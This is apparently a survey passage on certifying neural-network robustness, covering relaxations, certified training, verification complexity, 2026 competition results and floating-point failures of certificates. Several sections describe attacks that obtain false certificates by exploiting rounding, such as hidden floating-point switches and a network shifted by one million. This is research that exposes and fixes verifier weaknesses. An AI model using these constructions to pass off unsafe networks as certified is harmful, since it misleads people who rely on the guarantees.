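Adding more inequalities does not always remove the need to split. For example, suppose the first layer of a network with one input x between −1 and 1 computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). At least one of these is always zero, so (a, b) lies on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) or the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Every convex set containing both segments also contains (1/2, 1/2), which the layer cannot output.

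Suppose the next layer computes a − max(0, a − b), which is the smaller of a and b. This is zero for every input x, but it would be 1/2 at (1/2, 1/2). A method that describes the first layer's outputs by a convex set and then works only with that set therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 1/2, however many inequalities it uses. Splitting at x = 0 solves the problem because each half produces only one of the segments.

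A different network for the same function could sometimes avoid the difficulty, for instance by giving all its units zero weight. But Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network computes the maximum of two inputs in a way that makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box of inputs. Training can therefore make a network easier to bound, but some functions will still need splitting or a relaxation that treats several units together.

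### Training networks that are easy to bound

Certified training uses these bounds in the loss. For each training image, it computes a lower bound on the correct label's lead over each other label, valid throughout the perturbation ball. The loss is the cross-entropy the network would have if every lead equalled its lower bound. This loss is at least as large as the true loss anywhere in the ball, so reducing it reduces a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. Computing the bounds takes ordinary arithmetic operations, so gradient descent can train the weights through them.

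With interval bounds, this loss favours networks whose intervals are tight. Near (1, 0), for example, a single unit max(0, 2·x1) could replace h1 and h2 and give the same scores. The interval bound on s would then be 1 − 2ε instead of 1 − 4ε, because the new unit has no x2 terms to cancel. But the replacement changes the labels elsewhere, for example from "plus" to "minus" at (0, 2). Requiring tight intervals everywhere can therefore make a network less accurate.

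Mixed losses reduce this pressure. MTL-IBP, the method behind the newest results in the 2026 competition report, trains on

(1 − κ)·(loss on attacked images) + κ·(loss from interval bounds),

with κ between 0 and 1. A small κ lets the network use cancellations that intervals cannot follow, and a more precise verifier then has to prove robustness after training.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six convolutional networks that Kaulen trained in this way. They ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images of each dataset, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column also counts the images on which the verifier ran out of time, so it gives an upper limit on robust accuracy.

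| Dataset and l∞ distance | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 30.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 32.4% |

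At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy but could be the more robust of the two, because the verifier left 14.3% of its images undecided. Verification time is therefore an obstacle at this distance. At 8/255, the verifier rarely times out, and a perfect one would add little more than one percentage point to certified accuracy. SortNet, the Lipschitz network that sorts its inputs, had already certified 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 in 2022, although Ladner and colleagues call the six networks state of the art.

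Randomized smoothing is competitive at the smaller distance. Salman and colleagues certified 58% of CIFAR-10 images at an l2 radius of 0.5, which implies an l∞ radius of about 2.3/255.

### Complexity in the worst case

For ReLU networks, deciding whether the label is constant on an l∞ ball is co-NP-complete. The problem is in co-NP because every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, namely a list of which units are positive at a counterexample. Given this list, the network is linear, and linear programming finds a counterexample in polynomial time. Because the problem is complete, a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in co-NP, and so prove P = NP.

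To show why the problem is this hard, Wurm constructs a network from a 3-SAT formula, which is a list of m clauses such as "a or b or not c". The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The first hidden layer turns each input into two numbers, one for the variable and one for its negation, and at most one of them is positive. For each clause, the network adds the three corresponding numbers and caps the sum at 1. The output is the total of these capped sums.

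On inputs of 0s and 1s, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. Wurm proves that rounding any input to 0s and 1s never lowers the output. Let the label be "plus" if the output exceeds m − 1/2 and "minus" otherwise, and consider the l∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the input with every coordinate equal to 1/2. The output at the centre is 0, so the label there is "minus". If some assignment satisfies all m clauses, the ball contains an input with output m. Otherwise the output never exceeds m − 1. The classifier is therefore robust on this ball exactly when the formula has no solution. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the network needs only 1,201 units besides its inputs.

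*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) examines whether such networks are rare exceptions that a little noise in the weights would remove. It proves that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every starting network, even after small independent random changes to every weight and constant, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. The proof relies on a gap, like the one between m − 1 and m, that small changes to the weights cannot close. The theorem does not predict running times for trained networks, nor does it rule out fast methods when there are few inputs or few unstable units, or when training produces large margins.

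Verification becomes harder still if the weights can also vary, for instance because of faults in a computer's memory. Each unit then multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs, so the constraints are no longer linear even when we fix which units are positive. Wurm proves that the safety question for ReLU networks is then complete for ∀ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a polynomial condition holds for all real numbers. This class contains co-NP and is probably larger.

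A small number of inputs does not make verification easy if the network is deep. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that finding an input that leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete even for networks with four inputs and at most four units per layer. They also study what happens when a network's output becomes its next input, as in a controller that acts repeatedly on a physical system. The question is whether some starting point in a box ever leads to a forbidden region:

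| Limit on the number of repetitions | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T, written as T strokes | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable |

NEXP is the version of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. It appears in the second row because binary notation is so compact that 20 digits can specify a million repetitions.

The proof uses the repeated network to simulate a Turing machine. It stores the machine's tape as the digits of real numbers in base 4, using only the digits 1 and 3 so that a continuous function can separate the two. The starting box also contains numbers with other digits, and by the connectedness argument from the section on continuity, a continuous map cannot convert them all to valid ones unless it is constant. Bournez and colleagues therefore reserve one of the four coordinates for a flag, which becomes positive as soon as the simulation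 reads an invalid digit. Undecidability requires unlimited repetition, so it does not affect an ordinary classifier, which evaluates its network once.

### Results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

None of the results in the previous section depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the refutation that week on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables. This grows more slowly than exp(cn) for every c > 0, which the hypothesis ruled out. For a million variables, the exponent is about n/4 if we ignore constants.

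The refutation does remove the support for a set of lower bounds by Froese and colleagues. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units per hidden layer has on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces, and a verifier can check them one by one. Froese and colleagues used the hypothesis to show that the exponent must grow in proportion to d when the depth is fixed, and in proportion to ℓ when d is fixed. They proved such bounds for several problems, including whether the output is ever positive, how large it can become, and whether one zonotope contains another. (A zonotope is a convex shape that some verifiers use to enclose a layer's possible outputs.)

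Froese and colleagues also proved a weaker result that still holds. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d. Under the standard assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm for this problem runs in time F(d)·N^c, where N is the size of the network's description and c does not depend on d. This result does not rule out an exponent such as √d, which the refuted hypothesis had excluded.

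*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) surveys assumptions that could replace the hypothesis. One is that no algorithm can decide in time 2^(o(k log k)) whether a graph with k² vertices in a k × k grid has a clique (a set of mutually connected vertices) with one vertex in each row. Molter explains that this would also rule out an exponent smaller than order k for finding cliques of size k in general graphs. Froese and colleagues start from a clique problem of this kind and build networks whose number of inputs is proportional to k, so the new assumption would restore their bound in d. The known 3-SAT algorithms do not refute the new assumption, but researchers adopted it only after they could no longer rely on the more general hypothesis that implied it.

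### The 2026 verification competition

The yearly competition measures how verifiers perform on particular networks, which is hard to predict from the worst case. In 2026 its regular track had 3,373 tasks in 24 benchmarks, up from 16 benchmarks in 2025, and the number of ranked tools rose from 7 to 13. Many tasks concern the robustness of an image classifier, but others involve aircraft collision avoidance, power grids or controllers. The table shows results for the regular track.

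| Tool | Place in 2026 | Place in 2025 | Properties reported as proved | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | new | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 4 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | new | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
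| nnenum | 11 | 6 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| Agate | 13 | new | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner solved 94% of the tasks. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 92%. SuperSimple only attacks the network and then computes linear bounds without splitting, yet it solved 46%. Simple methods can therefore solve much of the competition. However, SuperSimple proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, from which the designers had removed images that basic linear bounds can certify.

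The "wrong answers" column counts missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late programming error that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT's errors include 86 on a benchmark of sentence classifiers and 8 on a new version of SoundnessBench, the test with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's single error was also on SoundnessBench, which its own team designed. That team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, so the selection may favour the kinds of network its verifier handles well.

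A tool in the competition can also earn points for a correct verdict without proving it. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, uses sampling and optimization to search for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer states that these verdicts are unsound, but it still received points for 204 of them in 2026. Both Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

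In 2025, the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, so the organizers changed how they check counterexamples. They published two sets of results that year. The regular track had 62 wrong answers with no tolerance, and 495 when counterexamples could miss the required output by up to 10⁻⁶. SobolBox gave 437 of those 495. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must meet the input limits exactly. If its output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot disprove another tool's claim.

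Older tasks show verifiers' progress better than the total number of tasks solved each year, because the benchmarks changed between the two years. Three tools solved all 186 tasks for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 hidden units, within the limit of 116 seconds per task. When researchers first studied these tasks, some took days and others never finished. Four tools also solved all 100 tasks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks. On VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel.

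Other benchmarks remain difficult. The organizers chose 60 tasks from the six networks with mixed-loss training so as to include hard cases. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them and Vibecheck 33. On traffic-sign classifiers whose units output only +1 or −1, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 tasks, but no tool proved robustness in any of the other nine.

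## Certificates under floating-point arithmetic

Most certificates are proofs about a network that computes with real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In the common float32 format, a number has 24 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers are 2^−23 apart just above 1 and 2 apart just above 2^24. An operation returns the representable number nearest to the exact result or, if two are equally near, the one whose last binary digit is 0.

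When the margin is tiny, rounding can change the label. In the two-input example, the input (1/2 + 2^−24, 1/2) gives h1 = 1 + 2^−24 and h2 = 2^−24 in exact arithmetic, so s = 2^−23 and the label is "plus". In float32, h1 is halfway between 1 and the next larger float32 number and rounds to 1. Adding h2 gives 1 + 2^−24, which rounds to 1 again, so s = 0 and the label is "minus".

Because of this rounding error, a certificate that is valid in exact arithmetic is false for the program that runs. At (3/4, 1/2), s is 1/2, so the Lipschitz bound of 2 certifies "plus" for every input closer than 1/4. The mislabelled input is 1/4 − 2^−24 away, which is within the certified distance.

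### The order of additions

If the program computes (h1 − 1) + h2 instead of (h1 + h2) − 1, the same input gives s = 2^−24 and the label "plus". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simpler example. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in single precision (float32) and 1 in double precision (float64). Moving the 1 to the end gives 1 in both. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, so the order of the additions depends on the hardware and software, and can vary from one run to the next.

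Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the outputs of the real-valued network, while a practically sound one bounds every output that the deployed program can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. For example, a verifier working in double precision can correctly enclose the sum above in the interval [1, 1], but a float32 program returns 0. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would give the same interval.

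The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order or precision of the arithmetic, so an attacker can use such a sum as a hidden switch that changes a network's behaviour on one kind of machine. Szász and colleagues built networks with these switches, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

### False certificates from verifiers and smoothing

Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because they certify inputs right up to the decision boundary. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened images until a complete verifier only just certified them. They then made tiny random changes to the worst input in the perturbation ball until rounding errors changed its label. With 64 images and five ways of running the network's convolutions, they found false certificates in 82 of 320 cases. This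 attack could not work against the incomplete verifier CROWN, which certified none of the darkened MNIST images, but CROWN failed when they could also choose the network's weights. They warn against relying on certifying a slightly larger ε than needed, since an attacker who chooses the weights can amplify the rounding errors.

Randomized smoothing has a different weakness. Its theorem assumes that noisy copies of two nearby inputs have similar distributions, but in floating-point arithmetic their last digits can depend on the original input. Voráček and Hein (2022) exploit this in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* with a base classifier that returns 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, and 0 otherwise, where a = 210/255. In real arithmetic it always returns 1. In floating-point arithmetic, the subtraction and addition can lose the last digits of x, but they almost never do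 if x is the sum of a and some noise. The classifier therefore returns 1 for practically all noisy copies of a but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of 1.26 at a, although the smoothed classifier assigns the other label to 0, which is only 0.82 away.

To keep floating-point noise out of the calculation, Voráček and Hein round each noisy pixel value to a whole brightness step before classification, using random integers to draw the rounded values directly from their exact probabilities. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 50.2% with both the old and the new procedure. Certifying an image took 9.82 seconds with the old procedure. The new one took 9.87 seconds when the same noise was reused for every image and 31.7 seconds with fresh noise. Reuse is safe for images chosen independently of the noise, but an attacker who knows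 the noise could look for an image on which that noise produces a misleading vote.

### Counterexamples to a formally verified certifier

Lipschitz certificates usually underestimate the true radius, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that this slack is not enough to absorb rounding errors. The paper examines a certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray that has a computer-checked proof of correctness and does its own calculations in exact fractions. The proof assumes that the network also computes exactly.

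Murray perturbed test images until they crossed the decision boundary, then bisected back towards each original image to find a certified input whose certified ball contained an input with a different label. The search stopped after finding 30 such counterexamples for each of three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Their certified radii were all between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. In float16, which has 11 significant binary digits, the radii reached 9 × 10^−3.

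At the l2 distances these networks were designed for, from 0.141 to 0.3, an attack restricted to 8-bit images found no false certificates. Murray then changed the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the resulting shift from the output. In real arithmetic, these changes almost cancel and leave the Lipschitz bounds unchanged. But neighbouring float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors become about a million times larger.

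The altered network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the verified certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another 8-bit image within that distance that the network labeled differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. Someone who supplies a network can therefore obtain false certificates for ordinary images, even from a certifier without programming errors.

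### Adding rounding errors to the certificate

Increasing the Lipschitz constant enough to account for rounding would make the certificates useless. In float32, adding 1 to 2^−24 gives 1, but adding 1 to the next larger number, 2^−24 + 2^−47, gives 1 + 2^−23. The output changes about 17 million times as much as the input. Murray says that a floating-point network is not Lipschitz at all, though strictly, every function on finitely many inputs is Lipschitz.

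Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-valued network and bounds the rounding errors separately. Let m(x) be the lead of the label over a rival as the program computes it at x, and let L bound how fast the exact lead can change. The certificate requires, for every rival,

m(x) − L·ε − E_x − E_ball > 0.

Here E_x bounds the difference between the computed and exact leads at x, and E_ball bounds it everywhere in the perturbation ball. The exact lead at x is at least m(x) − E_x. At any other input in the ball, the exact lead is at most L·ε lower than it is at x, and the computed lead is at most E_ball lower than the exact lead at that input.

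In the two-input example, the rounding errors in s total at most 2.5 · 2^−24 in the ball around (3/4, 1/2), and there is no error at the centre. The certified radius therefore shrinks from 1/4 to 1/4 − 1.25 · 2^−24, which is just enough to exclude the mislabelled input.

For a deeper network, Murray bounds the error D_k after layer k by

D_k = α_k·D_(k−1) + β_k.

The factor α_k is slightly larger than the spectral norm of the layer's weights and accounts for the growth of earlier errors. The term β_k covers new rounding errors. It is roughly the product of n·u, the largest possible Euclidean norm of the layer's input, and the spectral norm of the matrix of the weights' absolute values, where n is the number of inputs to the layer and u is 2^−24 in float32. For n = 3072, n·u is about 0.0002 in float32. In float16 it is 1.5, which makes the bound useless. The method also checks that no number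 in the calculation exceeds the format's range.

The certifier's own calculations must also be sound. Zhou and colleagues estimate Lipschitz constants using arbitrary-precision intervals and always round the endpoints outwards, but their method does not scale to large networks. Tobler and colleagues use exact fractions, and take tens of hours to bound the spectral norms for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray computes the bounds in 19.5 seconds using Gram iteration, which replaces a matrix A by AᵀA and so squares its spectral norm. After k steps, the 2^k-th root of the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For a matrix whose 512 singular values all equal 1, the Frobenius norm is 22.6, but after 12 steps the bound is within 0.1% of the true spectral norm of 1. Murray runs the steps in float64 and adds a bound on their rounding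 errors.

The proof assistant Rocq has checked all the paper's numbered theorems, taking some standard facts about spectral norms as axioms. Murray developed the proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and personally audited the definitions, axioms and main statements, whose relevance Rocq cannot check. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python without a correctness proof, so a programming error could still produce a false certificate.

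### The cost in certified accuracy

The new certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual distances. The table shows its certified accuracy on normally trained networks. HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 and used the results to tighten the error bounds.

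| Dataset | l2 distance | Assuming real arithmetic | Sound for float32 | Sound for float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

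The loss is large only on CIFAR-10. The error bound grows with the norm of the input, which is about 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε for 62-class EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, because the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses less than one percentage point. Most of the lost CIFAR-10 certificates are probably true, since the measurements recover over half of the loss and the attack on 8-bit images found no counterexample.

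Each certificate takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray compared the method with ERAN, the only other public verifier found to be sound for floating-point networks of this size. ERAN had the easier task of certifying smaller l∞ boxes inside the l2 balls. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy fell from 41.3% in real arithmetic to 3.0% for float32, even though the test undercounted ERAN's rounding errors. On MNIST, ERAN's certified accuracy was 96.7%, still slightly higher than that of Murray's method.

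Many leading verifiers do not account for rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, nnenum and NNV among those that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

The new guarantee's error bound for sums holds for any order of additions, but the Rocq proof covers only one fixed order. The guarantee does not cover hardware that merges several operations or uses lower precision internally. TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 results with zero, which requires slightly larger error terms. Murray derived these terms without a machine-checked proof.

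### What floating-point networks can represent

Rounding also makes some networks more expressive. In float32, (x + 2^23) − 2^23 rounds any x between 0 and 1 to either 0 or 1, because neighbouring numbers just above 2^23 are 1 apart. These two operations therefore produce a step function, which additions alone cannot do in real arithmetic.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, use such effects to prove that for any function on inputs between −1 and 1, with its values rounded to floating-point numbers, some floating-point network computes the rounded function exactly at every floating-point input. Interval propagation through this network also returns the exact smallest and largest values that the rounded function takes on every box of inputs. Earlier theorems for real-valued networks show only that networks can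 approximate continuous functions, since these theorems must cover infinitely many inputs.

If a classifier is robust at certain inputs for some l∞ distance, some network assigns those inputs the same labels as the classifier and can be proved robust at them by interval analysis. The intervals bound the results of the rounded calculation itself, and every combination of scores in the final intervals for the perturbation ball gives the same label.

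The theorem assumes that the computer rounds to the nearest floating-point number and adds from left to right. It also assumes mild conditions on the activation function, which ReLU and sigmoid satisfy if the computer rounds their values correctly. The construction depends on particular rounding errors, so a network with the same weights might compute a different function on a machine that adds in a different order.

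The theorem shows that requiring an interval proof does not limit which robust classifiers a network can represent, but it does not give a practical way to build such a network. Hwang and colleagues add up separate subnetworks for the boxes on which the function is large enough, and even a single float32 input has about 2 × 10^18 intervals between −1 and 1.

### Images on a finite grid

A deployed classifier has finitely many possible inputs. If it always gives the same output for the same input, we can in principle answer any question about its robustness within a ball by running it on every input in that ball. This tests the actual program, so we don't need to analyse rounding errors separately. It is feasible if an attacker can change only one given pixel, which has 256³, or about 17 million, possible colours. But it is infeasible for an l2 ball of radius 36/255 around a typical CIFAR-10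 image, which contains more than 10^900 other 8-bit images even if we count only those in which 1,296 of the 3,072 values change by one step.

An image can be more robust on a finite grid than over the real numbers. In the two-input example, a verifier checking the l∞ ball of radius 1/2 around (1, 0) finds the counterexample (1/2, 0). But if the inputs are multiples of 1/255, neither coordinate can equal 1/2, and every permitted input in the ball has the label "plus". A verifier that is complete for real inputs may therefore reject images that are robust on the grid. If ε is less than 1/255, the ball contains no other 8-bit image, so Murray's counterexamples with tiny radii cannot be pairs of 8-bit images.

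Some neighbouring images on the grid still have different labels, by the chain argument from the section on continuity. Rounding errors inside the network also remain, as the false certificates for the altered networks show.

Whole-number arithmetic can prevent those errors. Float32 represents every whole number up to 2^24 exactly. If the pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the weights are whole numbers from −21 to 21, the weighted sum of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values is at most 16,450,560 in absolute value, which is below 2^24. The result is therefore exact regardless of the order of the additions.

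Jia and Rinard suggest a similar method for the whole network. If all values are multiples of s0 and all weights are multiples of s1, the exact sums are multiples of s0·s1. When the rounding error is less than half of s0·s1, rounding a computed sum to the nearest multiple of s0·s1 recovers the exact result. A verifier and a deployed network can then compute exactly the same results. Proving robustness may still be too hard, as it was for the traffic-sign classifiers in the 2026 competition.
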